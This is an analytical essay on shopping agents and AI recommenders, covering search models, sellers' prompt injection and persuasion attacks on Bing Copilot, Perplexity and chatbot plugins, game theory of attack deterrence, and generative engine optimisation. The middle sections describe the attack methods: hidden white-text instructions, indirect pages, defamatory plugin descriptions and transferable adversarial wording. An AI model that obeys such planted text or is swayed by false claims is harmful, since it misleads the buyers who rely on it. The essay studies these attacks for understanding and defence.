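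An agent that cannot check every seller has to decide where to start and when to stop. Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem mathematically in *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets*. Several of them also worked on Magentic Marketplace, but their model applies to any technology that makes checking easier or more thorough.

In the model, a product meets a consumer's need only if it passes a series of pass/fail tests, called screens. For a caterer, the screens might be whether it is free on the day, can cook without nuts, and makes good food. The consumer can check the first few screens before buying, at a cost for each, but learns the results of the rest only after the purchase.

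The consumer gives each seller a score, called an index. With one screen before the purchase and one after it, the formula is

index = value × chance of passing the later screen − price − inspection cost ÷ chance of passing inspection

Suppose a suitable caterer is worth 100 to the consumer and charges 40. Inspection costs 2, and the caterer passes it with probability 0.5. The food then turns out to be good with probability 0.8. The index is

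100 × 0.8 − 40 − 2 ÷ 0.5 = 80 − 40 − 4 = 36

The cost of 2 counts as 4 because only half of such inspections succeed, so a consumer pays for two of them, on average, per success. (With several screens to inspect, the last term becomes a sum, in which each screen's cost is divided by the chance of passing that screen and all later ones that can be inspected.)

The index is the value of a guaranteed alternative that would make the consumer indifferent about inspecting. A caterer that has passed inspection is worth 80 − 40 = 40 on average. If the consumer could have 36 for certain, inspecting this caterer would offer a 50% chance of gaining an extra 4, which is worth 2, the same as the inspection costs.

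The best seller to check first may be one that is less likely to pass. Suppose a second caterer also charges 40 and costs 2 to inspect, but passes only a quarter of the time. When it passes, its food is good with probability 0.9, so its index is 90 − 40 − 8 = 42. Checking it first gives the consumer an expected gain of 24, compared with 23.25 in the opposite order. The consumer loses little by starting with the second caterer because they can still try the first if it fails.

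Lucier and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to inspect sellers from the highest index down, drop each one as soon as it fails a screen, and buy from the first that passes everything. Sellers with an index of zero or less are not worth inspecting.

Stopping at the first suitable product is therefore not always a mistake. It works here because the consumer starts with the most promising sellers and knows their prices in advance. The agents in Magentic Marketplace, however, took proposals in the order they arrived, which may be unrelated to quality or price.

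### What later consumers inherit

Consumers in the model do not know a seller's true chances of passing each screen, so they estimate those chances from the experience of earlier consumers, which the platform collects and shares. Each search therefore affects which sellers later consumers inspect.

This can go wrong if a good seller has a few unlucky failures early on. Its index may then fall to zero or below, even for the consumer who would value its product most. Nobody inspects it again, so no new evidence can correct the mistake. Lucier and colleagues call such a seller "lost". They prove that every seller ends up either lost or "learned". Consumers' estimates for a learned seller settle on the true probabilities.

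Cheaper search makes the market less likely to lose a good seller. Suppose that no consumer values the first caterer's service at more than 100 and everyone knows that its food is good with probability 0.8. Consumers start with no information about its chance of passing inspection, and after s passes and f failures they estimate it as (s + 1) ÷ (s + f + 2). If inspection costs 10, the index for a consumer who values the service at 100 starts at 20, falls to 10 after one failure and reaches 0 after a second. The true pass probability is 0.5, so at least a quarter of the time the market loses a caterer whose true index is 20. If inspection costs 2, the index reaches 0 only after 18 failures in a row at the start, which has a probability of about 1 in 262,000.

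Lucier and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the cost of inspecting some screens falls and nothing else changes, consumers collectively still learn about every seller they would have learned about before, and possibly more. They are also at least as well off in the long run. Lower costs change which sellers people inspect and when, but each inspection of a seller still reveals its screens in order until one fails. A seller's tenth inspection therefore yields the same evidence at either cost, even if it happens at a different time. When costs are lower, consumers just tolerate worse evidence before they give up.

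The researchers also simulated markets with 15 sellers, five screens and 5,000 consumers. Nearly all the sellers survived at the two lowest search costs tested. At the highest, ten times the lowest, consumers abandoned most of the sellers. In every setting with losses, most of the abandoned sellers were ones consumers should have kept inspecting.

#### When sellers pay for inspection

Sellers can also cover part of consumers' search costs, much as a car dealer might pay people to take a test drive. With AI agents, a seller could pay for the computation an agent uses to examine its product. In *Subsidizing Sequential Search*, Candelas, Immorlica and Lucier (2026) find that better sellers offer subsidies at least as large as those of worse sellers. Suppose a sale earns $20 and a full subsidy costs $2. A seller whose product suits half of all customers earns an average of $10 per inspection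 before the subsidy, so the subsidy is worth paying. A seller whose product suits one customer in twenty earns only $1 and would lose money by paying it.

Consumers can therefore use the size of the subsidy as a guide to quality and start by inspecting the sellers who offer the most. But the best sellers all cover the full cost of inspection, so their subsidies do not help consumers tell them apart. In the model, a platform that sells these subsidies maximises its profit by setting a price that leads to more inspection than is efficient. Consumers do not lose from this, because sellers bear the cost.

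### When more thorough checks harm the market

Agents may also make search more informative by checking things that people used to discover only after buying. The model represents this as moving a screen from after the purchase to before it, without changing the chance that the product meets the need. For example, a consumer whose agent asks about nuts before ordering avoids paying for a meal that half the guests cannot eat.

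The effect of more informative search on later consumers depends on what the platform records. Lucier and colleagues compare markets where one fee covers the whole inspection. If the platform records the result of each screen, more informative search never harms learning or consumers in the long run, as long as prices are fixed. If it records only whether the seller passed the whole inspection, more informative search can harm both.

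They prove this with an example of a single seller, given here with the amounts multiplied by 100 to make it easier to follow. A caterer charges nothing, a suitable meal is worth 100 and an inspection costs 20. Consumers know that half of caterers are flexible and can meet 99% of customers' dietary needs, while the other half are inflexible and can meet only 1%. This caterer is flexible, but consumers do not know that.

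In the first market, the inspection covers only dietary needs. In the second, it also covers another requirement, such as being free on the right date, which caterers of either kind meet for two thirds of customers' requests.

| | Diet only | Diet and date |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the flexible caterer passes inspection | 99% | 66% |
| Chance that the meal is then satisfactory | 50% | 75% |
| Overall chance of a satisfactory meal | 49.5% | 49.5% |
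| Index before anyone has inspected | 10 | 15 |
| Chance that the market loses the flexible caterer | about 1% | at least 34% |

The more thorough inspection looks better to the first consumer, who gives the caterer an index of 15 instead of 10. In either market, though, a single failure at the first inspection makes everyone give up on the caterer. A flexible caterer fails that inspection 1% of the time in the first market and 34% of the time in the second, where the usual cause is a wrong date. Consumers who see only "failed" cannot rule out that the food was the cause. Their estimate of the chance of passing falls from 33% to 17%, and the index falls to about −40.

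In either market, each later consumer gains 29.5 on average if the market learns about the caterer and nothing if it loses the caterer. Averaged over both possibilities, the long-run gain is about 29.2 with the simple inspection and at most 19.5 with the thorough one.

Recording the reason for each failure would solve this problem. Of every 34 failures by the flexible caterer in the second market, 33 are due to the date and one to the diet. A record that the date was the reason would also show that the caterer had passed the dietary check, so these failures would improve the caterer's reputation for flexibility.

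In the simulations of a larger market, such detail could make a big difference. When consumers could check all five screens in advance, an average of 13.3 of the 15 sellers survived if the platform recorded the result of each screen, but only 6.7 if it recorded just an overall pass or fail. Consumer utility was 0.92 in the first case and 0.76 in the second. A typical seller passed all five screens only about 13% of the time, so the second platform recorded mostly failures, with no indication of which screens the seller had failed.

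In the main simulation, however, more thorough checks did not make consumers worse off. The benefit of avoiding bad purchases outweighed the loss of sellers, even with overall results only. Utility fell at some levels of thoroughness only in some variants, which changed features such as the number of sellers or the range of prices. The example proves only that harm is possible, not that it is likely. More informative search can also hurt consumers in another way once sellers can change their prices.

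In the basic model, a platform can provide the detailed feedback by sharing only how often each seller has passed and failed each screen, without publishing agents' conversations. Even these counts could disclose sensitive information, especially about sellers with few customers.

The model assumes that consumers search optimally, but the agents in Magentic Marketplace did not. Such mistakes could make the learning problem worse. If agents buy from whoever replies first, a slow but excellent seller gets few purchases and little feedback, so later consumers may never discover how good it is. Neither study tests this, because Magentic Marketplace has no feedback between customers and the model has no mistaken agents.

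Lucier and colleagues also assume that inspections reveal the truth and that consumers report their results honestly. In a real market, a buyer agent would get much of its information before a purchase from the seller's agent. A caterer that wants a booking, for example, has a reason to say its kitchen can avoid nuts even if it can't.

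## Why sellers who manipulate AI agents face a prisoner's dilemma

Preference manipulation targets the language model itself, whereas a seller that lies about its product is still answering the buyer's question. If the manipulation works, it takes sales from rivals, who can easily copy it. Once all the sellers use it, the recommendations get worse and the sellers can end up with fewer sales than they started with. Experiments on commercial systems in 2024 found this pattern, although the incentives were not quite those of a strict prisoner's dilemma.

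### Planted instructions and persuasion

Preference manipulation takes two main forms, planted instructions and persuasion. A seller might plant an instruction for the model to recommend one camera and ignore the rest. Bansal and colleagues tried this kind of attack, called prompt injection, on their simulated customers. It works because language models cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from instructions in the text they are reading. With persuasion, the model still tries to find the best camera for the user, but the seller gives it a false or irrelevant reason to pick a particular one.

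Suppose you send an assistant to collect brochures and buy you a camera. One seller might plant an instruction by slipping a note into its brochure, forged in your name, that tells the assistant to stop looking. Another might use persuasion, such as claiming an award the camera never won.

Planted instructions and false claims need different defences. Developers can train a model to put the user's instructions above any it finds on a web page, or mark the user's text so that the model can recognise it. Neither measure helps against the invented award, which contains no instruction, so somebody has to check whether the claim is true.

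Persuasion is also hard to separate from ordinary marketing. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2025) points out that models favour text that closely matches the user's request. A shop that says it sells "the best and cheapest smartphones" may therefore be chosen when someone asks for the best and cheapest smartphone, even if the claim is false. But matching the words customers search for is standard advice for ranking well in search engines.

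### Tests on Bing, Perplexity and chatbot plugins

Nestaas and colleagues ran the first experiments on how sellers' attacks interact, mostly in early 2024. They put up 50 web pages about invented cameras, books and news stories, and planted instructions on some of them. They asked two AI search engines, Microsoft's Bing Copilot and Perplexity, for recommendations.

An ordinary search would not have found these new pages, so the researchers wrote requests that directed the search engines to their site. A real seller would first have to get its text to the model, a step these tests skip. That may not be very hard. When the researchers asked Bing Copilot about popular topics such as films, recipes and stadiums, it read at least one page from outside Bing's top ten results in half of the searches.

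#### One attacker

Nestaas and colleagues tested invented cameras against real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Bing Copilot recommended an invented camera 34.0% of the time without planted text and 59.4% of the time with it. It recommended the real cameras 57.9% of the time, so adding a few lines to a page got an unknown seller recommended about as often as famous brands. (The rates can add up to more than 100% because an answer can recommend several products.) The researchers report the same 57.9% before and after the attack, probably because both figures come from the same trials, so the test can't show whether the real brands lost recommendations.

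In another test, Bing Copilot always recommended both of two invented, competing cameras when neither page contained an attack. An attack could not raise the attacker's own rate any further, but it did lower the rival's, making the attacker 2.5 times as likely to be recommended as the rival.

The results also held when the search engine was not sent to a particular site. The researchers' laboratory has two real pages that rank among the top five results for its web address. The researchers added a footnote to one page claiming that the page was the only reliable source about their work. Perplexity and GPT-4o repeated the claim. Bing Copilot and Perplexity often left out the laboratory's main website, even though it was the top search result.

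Nestaas and colleagues also tested plugins, which are outside tools a chatbot can use to, for instance, fetch news or find flights. The model reads a short description of each plugin and decides which to call. An attack in the description made a news plugin up to 7.2 times as likely to be chosen as its rivals, and in some cases raised its selection rate from zero to over 90%. Praise alone did not work here, but extreme claims did, such as accusing the makers of the other plugins of serious crimes. These claims worked even without an explicit instruction, so a perfect defence against planted instructions would not have stopped them.

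#### Several attackers

The researchers then had four invented products compete and raised the number of attackers from none to four. When all four attacked, each got fewer recommendations than when none attacked. The researchers describe this as a form of prisoner's dilemma, because a seller gains by attacking no matter how many others attack.

Nestaas and colleagues' own charts do not fully support that description. Each chart has four signed numbers, which they do not explain. There are also four steps from no attackers to four, and the numbers are consistent with the change in a seller's own recommendation rate when it becomes the next attacker. A value of +0.32, for example, would mean that attacking raised the seller's rate by 32 percentage points. The table shows these numbers for cameras on Bing Copilot and books on Perplexity, which let users pick the model.

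| System | No one else attacks | One other attacks | Two others attack | Three others attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Copilot | 0.00 | +0.32 | +0.28 | −0.16 |
| Perplexity, default model | 0.00 | +0.26 | +0.41 | −0.05 |
| Perplexity, Mistral Large | +0.18 | +0.29 | +0.28 | −0.32 |
| Perplexity, Claude 3 Opus | −0.05 | +0.17 | −0.07 | −0.99 |

In a strict prisoner's dilemma, every number would be positive. Read this way, the last seller to attack loses on all four systems, and the first gains only with Mistral Large. Some of the small numbers may be noise, but −0.99 cannot be. A rate can only fall by 99 points if it starts at 99% or more and ends at 1% or less, so Claude 3 Opus must have recommended the last book without an attack almost every time, then almost stopped recommending it when its seller attacked too. This fits the researchers' remark that Claude often refused to recommend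 anything when it encountered several attacks.

These incentives are closer to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each wants to keep going only if the other swerves. On Bing Copilot, there are two kinds of equilibrium. In the first, nobody attacks and no seller gains by starting. In the second, three of the four sellers attack, none of them gains by stopping, and the fourth does better by staying out. With Claude 3 Opus, the second kind has only two attackers. All four attacking is never an equilibrium, though with Perplexity's default model the last seller loses so little by attacking that it might well join in.

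The table understates the temptation to attack because it counts any recommendation, even one shared with three rivals. A seller would much rather have its product be the only one named. Nestaas and colleagues found that when Perplexity recommended a single book, that book's seller had almost always attacked. The first attacker on Bing Copilot gains nothing in the table but may still gain sales, since its rivals appear less often.

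The results of the plugin tests also varied by model. One news plugin was neutral and drew on many publishers, while each of the others offered a single source. Claude 3 Opus normally chose the neutral plugin, but a single attacker could override that preference. When several plugins attacked, Claude went back to the neutral one or chose none. GPT-4 Turbo mostly ignored the neutral plugin. With that model, the plugins faced a true prisoner's dilemma, because attacking always benefited the attacker but the plugins received fewer calls overall as more of them attacked.

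### What later models do

These systems are now old. Nestaas and colleagues warned the affected companies in March 2024, and Microsoft added protections to Bing. Some of the later models that Bansal and colleagues tested resisted planted instructions well, but others did not. A seller cannot choose which model will read its listing, so the attack may be worth trying as long as some buyers use a vulnerable model.

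Researchers have since worked on text that is harder to spot. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) presents a program that adds words to a product's text one at a time, looking for wording that moves the product to the top of a model's ranking but still reads naturally. Earlier methods had to sacrifice some ranking improvement to keep the text natural, or the reverse. The wording also worked on models other than the one it was developed on, so a seller could develop an attack on a freely available model and use it against a commercial one.

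*VirusCascade* (2026) studies recommenders that remember past interactions. The attacker changes only the product's description, which must read like normal shop text. They try to make the recommender repeatedly judge the product worth recommending, until that judgement enters its memory and affects later recommendations. Removing the text from the listing might not undo the damage by then.

Language models also make such text easier to write. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that they produce fluent, varied attack text that often gets past filters built around known patterns. Some wording that sways models, such as a claim to be a best seller, needs no disguise. Progress against planted instructions has probably pushed sellers towards persuasion more than it has removed the incentive to manipulate.

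### How sellers could hold back

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, both players defect. But sellers compete month after month, so a seller that attacks today can expect its rival to retaliate. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, works out when the fear of retaliation is enough to deter attacks.

The model has two sellers with equally good products. They share a market of fixed size, and each decides every month whether to attack. The result depends on four numbers:

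- p is the probability that an attack succeeds.
- c is the cost of an attack, as a fraction of the month's total market.
- β is the fraction of the market that remains if both attacks succeed, since users lose trust in bad recommendations.
- δ is what a dollar of next month's profit is worth to the seller today. A patient seller has a δ close to 1.

If only one attack succeeds, that seller gets the whole market. If none does, they split it equally. This gives four possible payoffs for a month:

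R = 1/2 (neither attacks)

T = p + (1 − p)/2 − c (only this seller attacks)

S = (1 − p)/2 (only the rival attacks)

Q = βp²/2 + p(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 − c (both attack)

The formula for Q covers three cases. With probability p², both attacks succeed and each seller gets half of what is left of the market. With probability p(1 − p), only this seller's attack succeeds. With probability (1 − p)², both attacks fail and the sellers split the market as usual.

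Suppose two kettle makers share a market worth $100,000 a month. An attack succeeds 60% of the time and costs $10,000, and if both succeed, only 40% of the market remains. So p = 0.6, c = 0.1 and β = 0.4, which gives T = 0.7, R = 0.5, Q = 0.292 and S = 0.2. In dollars, one seller's monthly profit is:

| | Rival holds back | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Seller holds back | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Seller attacks | $70,000 | $29,200 |

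Attacking pays more in both columns, but if both attack, each earns $20,800 less than if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose each seller holds back as long as the other does, but attacks every month for ever after the other has attacked once. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. A seller who always holds back earns R every month. The value of that today is

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

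A seller who attacks earns T in the first month and Q in every later one, which is worth

T + δQ/(1 − δ)

Holding back is at least as good if the first amount is no smaller than the second. Rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − Q) = (p − 2c)/(p − βp² + p²)

For the kettle makers, this is 0.4/0.816, or about 0.49. An attack gains the seller $20,000 in the first month and loses $20,800 in each later month. The gain and the losses balance when δ is 0.49, because the seller then gives all the later months combined slightly less weight than the first.

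That threshold is very low. A firm that discounts future profits by 10% a year has a monthly δ of about 0.99. But δ also has to reflect the chance that the seller closes before next month, so only sellers who expect to close soon would fall below the threshold. A seller who is 60% likely to close within the month has a δ of about 0.4, and would attack.

Passing the threshold makes it possible for the sellers to hold back, but does not guarantee it. If each expects the other to attack every month, attacking is the best response however patient they are, so neither can get out of this equilibrium alone.

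### Why a partial defence can backfire

Restraint is easier to sustain when attacks cost more. If an attack cost $15,000 instead of $10,000, the threshold would drop from 0.49 to 0.37. Restraint is harder to sustain when an attack by both sellers damages the market less, because retaliation is then a weaker punishment. With β at 0.8, the threshold would rise to 0.60.

Hu shows that a defence that makes attacks fail more often can encourage sellers to attack. Suppose the cost of an attack is proportional to its success rate, with c = 0.1p, and a new defence cuts the success rate from 0.6 to 0.2. The threshold then rises from 0.59 to 0.71, so sellers with a δ of 0.65 no longer have a reason to hold back.

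This happens because the defence weakens the retaliation more than it weakens the attack. For the kettle makers, the gain from attacking first falls by two-thirds, from $24,000 to $8,000. But the loss in each later month, when both attack, falls by more than four-fifths, from $16,800 to $3,200. Most of that loss came from months in which both attacks succeeded, and these are now 4% of months instead of 36%.

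The effect depends on what attacks cost. The table shows the threshold for β = 0.4 under three types of cost, which are equal when p is 1.

| Success rate p | Fixed cost, c = 0.1 | Proportional cost, c = 0.1p | Steeper cost, c = 0.1p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.86 |

With the fixed cost, a strong defence removes the incentive to attack. At a success rate of 0.2, the attack gains the kettle maker $10,000 on average and costs $10,000, so the expected profit is zero. A fixed cost also seems more realistic, since the attacker pays for the attack even if it is blocked.

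But writing a few sentences costs far less than $10,000. Hu uses rough costs of $15, $50 and $450, based on what Pfrommer and colleagues spent on computing in similar experiments. With a fixed cost of $50, the kettle makers' threshold rises from 0.73 to 0.89 when the success rate drops from 0.6 to 0.2. So the paradox still holds if attacks are cheap, which they probably are.

A partial defence does harm if sellers were holding back before and now start attacking, because at least one attack then succeeds in 36% of months, up from none. If sellers were already attacking every month, the defence cuts the share of months with a successful attack from 84% to 36%. It seems unlikely that many sellers hold back today only because they fear retaliation, so in practice a partial defence will usually help.

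Hu also describes defences that have no effect. Suppose sellers can choose how strongly to attack, and the defence only limits the maximum strength. With a proportional cost and a δ of 0.5, an attacker in the model does best with a success rate of 0.5, because a stronger attack would bring stronger retaliation. Lowering the maximum from 1 to 0.7 then changes nothing. But this assumes that both sellers attack with equal strength. If each chose independently, each would do best with the strongest possible attack whatever the other did, so any limit would have an effect.

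### How the result depends on the assumptions

Hu's model assumes that each seller sees at the end of the month whether the other has attacked. Hu calls this a best case, because real sellers would only see signs such as their rankings, traffic and the answers that assistants give. Nestaas and colleagues hid some of their planted text in tiny white letters on a white page. They also put attacks on pages with no visible link to the product that benefited. On Bing Copilot, these indirect attacks worked at most 25% of the time, compared with 95–100% for direct ones. But in 80% of the successful cases, the answer did not mention the page containing the attack.

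The threshold rises quickly if attacks are hard to see. If a rival has only a 10% chance of noticing an attack each month, and the seller keeps attacking until it is noticed, the kettle makers' threshold rises from 0.49 to 0.91. False alarms are also a problem, because AI recommendations change from one query to the next even without attacks, and a seller whose product disappears from an answer may wrongly blame a rival. If this happens in 5% of months, restraint lasts 20 months on average before a mistake ends it permanently.

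#### Milder retaliation

Permanent retaliation is an extreme response, and it hurts the seller who carries it out. Hu therefore also considers a version of tit-for-tat, in which the rival attacks once in return and then both hold back again. The threshold becomes

δ ≥ 1 − 2c/p

For the kettle makers, this is 0.67 instead of 0.49. Sellers need more patience because the punishment ends after a month. The sellers never attack in the same month, so β has no effect.

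The paradox also depends on how the cost is set. If the cost is 0.1p, the threshold is 0.8 whatever the success rate, so a partial defence neither helps nor harms. A lower success rate always makes restraint easier when the cost is fixed.

#### Attacks on the same model

The formula for Q treats the two attacks as independent, which may be wrong if both sellers exploit the same weakness in the same model. In the extreme case, the attacks always succeed or fail together. Mutual attacks then do more damage, because both succeed 60% of the time instead of 36%, and the kettle makers' threshold falls from 0.49 to 0.42. With a cost of 0.1p, the threshold is then 0.5 at every success rate, and the paradox disappears. Manipulation is so rewarding because many buyers rely on one model, but that shared reliance may also make it slightly easier for sellers to hold back, by linking the outcomes of their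 attacks.

Hu's model also doesn't account for the result with Claude 3 Opus, where the last seller to attack lost nearly everything. In the model, a seller whose rival attacks successfully gets nothing unless its own attack also succeeds, so apart from the cost, attacking back can only help. The experiments suggest that some systems respond to widespread attacks by refusing to recommend the attackers. Where that happens, the threat to attack forever is not credible, because a seller who carried it out would do better to stop.

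#### Unequal sellers

Real sellers differ in how well they can attack. Suppose one kettle maker's attacks succeed 60% of the time and the other's only 40%, and nothing else changes. The weaker attacker holds back if its δ is at least 0.27, but the stronger one needs a δ of at least 0.74. If both attack, the stronger seller earns only $7,200 a month less than if both hold back, so the threat of retaliation deters it less. Hu finds that sellers are also less willing to hold back when attacking costs them less or they care less about the future. Mutual restraint lasts only if the seller with the most to gain from attacking is willing to hold back.

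#### More sellers

Few product markets have only two sellers. Hu extends the model to larger numbers, but the formula contains an error. It gives every seller a winner's share without accounting for the chance that the seller does not win. When there are two sellers and both attack, the formula therefore gives each 0.532 instead of the correct 0.292.

With this corrected, restraint is much harder to sustain when there are many sellers. If ten sellers can each launch an attack that costs $1,000 and succeeds 60% of the time, each earns $10,000 when they all hold back. A lone attacker earns $63,000 on average. If all ten attack, each still earns nearly $9,000, because in the model the market shrinks only when every attack succeeds, which almost never happens. The threshold is 0.98, compared with 0.71 for two sellers with the same cost of attack. It would be lower if a few successful attacks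 were enough to drive users away.

With ten sellers, each would also find it harder to work out who had attacked. A seller that retaliated would hurt the eight who had done nothing as well as the attacker.

#### New sellers

The model has no new entrants, which may be its least realistic feature. Retaliation works only on sellers who expect to stay in the market. A newcomer can list a product, attack, take the sales for a month and close the account before anyone responds, then return under another name. Such a seller has a δ close to zero and attacks whenever one month's gain exceeds the cost of the attack.

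Newcomers may also gain the most from manipulation. In the camera test, the model recommended real brands 57.9% of the time, presumably because their names were in its training data, while invented cameras needed planted text to reach a similar rate. Unlike established brands, unknown sellers have no reputation to lose if someone discovers their planted text. Even if the large sellers in a market held back, they would have to either lose sales to newcomers or start attacking too.

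## What happens when every seller optimises its text for AI

Many sellers use generative engine optimisation (GEO) to make their web pages more appealing to AI systems, though most will never hide an instruction in a page. A seller might instead add figures, quote an expert, cut a long paragraph or put a summary at the top. None of this breaks a rule, and some of it improves the page. But an AI's answer has room for only a few products, so when every seller makes such changes, most of the gains cancel out.

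### Why one seller's gain does not predict the result for all

The best-known claim about GEO is that it raises visibility by "up to 40%". *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) traces the figure to a 2024 experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues, who coined the term GEO. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the top five Google results for a query, rewrote one of them, and measured how much of the answer drew on that page, counting earlier passages more heavily. Adding quotations raised the page's share from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative increase of about 41%.

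The five pages' shares always add up to 100%, so whatever one page gains, the other four lose. Adding citations, for example, raised the share of the fifth-ranked page by 115% but lowered that of the top page by 30%. If all five pages added quotations, their average share would still be 20%, so they could not each get 27.2%. Martinez, who reviewed 45 studies, concludes that tests with a single optimiser do not predict what happens once the others respond.

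### A contest for a fixed prize

Economists have a standard model for this kind of competition, in which contestants spend money or effort to win a share of a prize and don't get back what they spend. Corchón's *The theory of contests* sets out the model in general form.

Suppose four kettle makers compete for $100 of profit from AI recommendations. Each one's share equals its own spending on GEO divided by the total that all four spend. If a seller spends x and its rivals together spend X, it earns

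100 × x/(x + X) − x

One more dollar raises the seller's share by about X/(x + X)², so it brings in 100X/(x + X)² dollars. The seller should keep spending until this falls to $1. Because the sellers are identical, they all spend the same amount in equilibrium, so X = 3x and

100 × 3x/(4x)² = 1

x = 300/16 = 18.75

Each of the four sellers spends $18.75, for a total of $75, and still has a quarter of the market. It receives $25 and keeps $6.25 after its spending. If nobody had spent anything, each would have kept the full $25. But a seller that cuts back alone earns less. Halving its spending would save $9.38 but reduce what it receives by $10.71.

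With n sellers and a prize of V, each spends (n − 1)V/n² and keeps V/n². More sellers means less spending by each but more in total:

| Sellers | Each spends | All spend together | Each keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25.00 | $50 | $25.00 |
| 4 | $18.75 | $75 | $6.25 |
| 10 | $9.00 | $90 | $1.00 |

Cheaper writing tools don't help the sellers in this model. If AI halves the cost of a rewrite, sellers buy twice as many and spend the same amount.

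The waste is large only if GEO works well, so that spending strongly affects each seller's share. Suppose instead that each seller's share depends on its spending raised to the power 0.1, so that doubling the spending increases its weight by only 7%. Each of the four kettle makers then spends $1.88 and keeps $23.13.

People in laboratory contests usually spend more than the model predicts, by an average of 72% across 30 experiments reported in *Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018). At that rate, the kettle makers would spend $32.25 each and lose $7.25. Possible reasons include the pleasure of winning, mistakes and a wish to do better than others. Companies may be more careful, but that is difficult with GEO because its returns are so hard to measure. However, people in these experiments spent less when luck played a larger part. AI answers vary a lot between runs, which should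 discourage some spending.

### How much rewriting achieves

The most thorough test of ordinary GEO, *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025), suggests that it does little. The benchmark contains more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents in six areas: shop products, video games, books, web questions, news and debates. In the shopping tests, a model received about ten product descriptions in no particular order and recommended the best five. The researchers rewrote one description and recorded whether the model then cited it earlier.

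They tested nine methods, such as using a more authoritative tone, adding statistics or simplifying the language. One method combined several of these edits, and another put a summary for AI systems at the top. Only three of the 54 combinations of method and area produced a statistically significant improvement with GPT-4o mini, all of them for shop products or video games, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

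The table shows how many places a shop product moved up the order of citations on average. A negative number means it moved down.

| Change | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| More authoritative tone | 0.11 | −0.53 |
| Added statistics | −0.07 | −0.82 |
| Several edits combined | 0.18 | −0.29 |
| Summary for AI at the top | 0.36 | −0.32 |
| Unedited, but placed first in the model's input | 2.77 | 1.61 |

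The averages hide some large shifts. With GPT-4o mini, the summary left 61.0% of products where they were, moved 26.2% up and 12.8% down. A seller who tests a rewrite on a few queries could easily mistake a lucky result for a method that works.

Placing a description first in the model's input had a far larger effect than any rewrite. Search systems usually decide that order, so traditional search engine optimisation (SEO), which aims to raise a page's search ranking, still matters.

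These results are consistent with the 41% gain from quotations because the two experiments measured different things. A page can supply more of an answer's words without the model citing it earlier. The order of recommendations probably matters more to a seller than its share of the words.

Both experiments also gave the model the page directly, whereas a search system normally has to find the page first. Martinez describes a test that included this step, SAGEO Arena, which used 171,003 documents and 2,700 queries. Rewriting the main text of pages made them about 9% less likely to reach the top 20 search results and 6% less likely to end up in the answer. A seller could therefore pay for a rewrite that would persuade the model but makes the page less likely to reach it.

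### What happens as more sellers join in

Puerto and colleagues also raised the number of rewritten descriptions from one in ten to all ten. They used the two best methods, for shop products and video games. The average gain per rewritten description shrank steadily towards zero.

When every seller optimises its text, the average gain in rank is zero, because one description can move up only if another moves down. But a seller that stops while its rivals continue would lose places. Suppose that adding a summary moves a product up by 0.04 places for each rival without one. The first of ten sellers to add a summary gains 9 × 0.04 = 0.36 places, as in the shopping test. When five sellers have one, each of the five has gained only 0.20 places. When nine have one, the tenth has dropped 0.36 places. It can recover them by adding its own summary, and then no seller has gained anything. In this example,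 adding a summary moves a seller up 0.36 places however many rivals already have one.

In *Beyond the Vacuum*, Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that pages lose ground if they stay the same while others change. They took 1,000 queries with five pages each, picked one page as the target, and rewrote between none and all four of its rivals. Adoption therefore ranged from 0 to 80% of the five pages, not counting any rewrite of the target. They rewrote the rivals using a mix of quotations, random combinations of edits, and AutoGEO, an earlier set of rules for rewriting pages.

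The table shows the target page's share of the answer, measured much as in the 2024 experiment, with the open model gpt-oss-120b writing the answers.

| Change to the target page | No rivals rewritten | Average over all adoption levels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 18.0% |
| Added quotations | 22.0% | 19.6% |
| Added statistics | 23.1% | 21.7% |
| AutoGEO | 27.2% | 24.8% |
| Edits chosen after reading the rivals' pages | 32.6% | 29.9% |

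The averages include the case where no rival changed anything, so they understate the loss under full competition. When all four rivals had rewritten their pages, targets with a single kind of edit had a smaller share than the roughly 20% each page gets when no seller edits, because some rivals used stronger methods. If all five sellers had used equally good methods, each would have returned to about 20%.

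The last row shows Sourirajan and colleagues' own solution, a small language model that reads all five pages and picks a combination from 15 kinds of edit. As adoption rose from zero to 80%, pages edited this way lost 11.4% of their original share of the answer, the smallest loss of any method. But the rivals never used this model. If they had, the average share would again have been 20%, and sellers would have had a reason to look for a better method.

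The winning rewrites also strayed furthest from the original pages. An AI judge scored their faithfulness at 4.90, compared with 8.29 for the unedited pages. Sourirajan and colleagues point out that any departure from the original lowers the score, including the addition of true facts. They told the model not to make up quotations, sources or numbers, but the score cannot show whether it always obeyed.

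### Whether the competition settles down

In the contest model, sellers reach an equilibrium and stop changing their spending. Real sellers keep revising their pages in response to each other, and this may never end. Suppose two sellers compete for $100, each edit costs $10 a month to maintain, and the seller with more edits gets everything. The first seller makes one edit, the second makes two, the first goes to three, and so on. When the first reaches nine, the second would need ten to win, which would cost the whole prize, so it removes all its edits. The first then needs only one edit to win, so it drops the other eight. The second can now win with two, and the race starts again.

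Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, study when such races end. In their model, publishers revise their documents one at a time, whenever a revision makes them better off. An AI system writes an answer and divides the credit according to how closely each document matches the answer. Revisions carry a penalty because they take a document further from what its publisher originally wanted to say.

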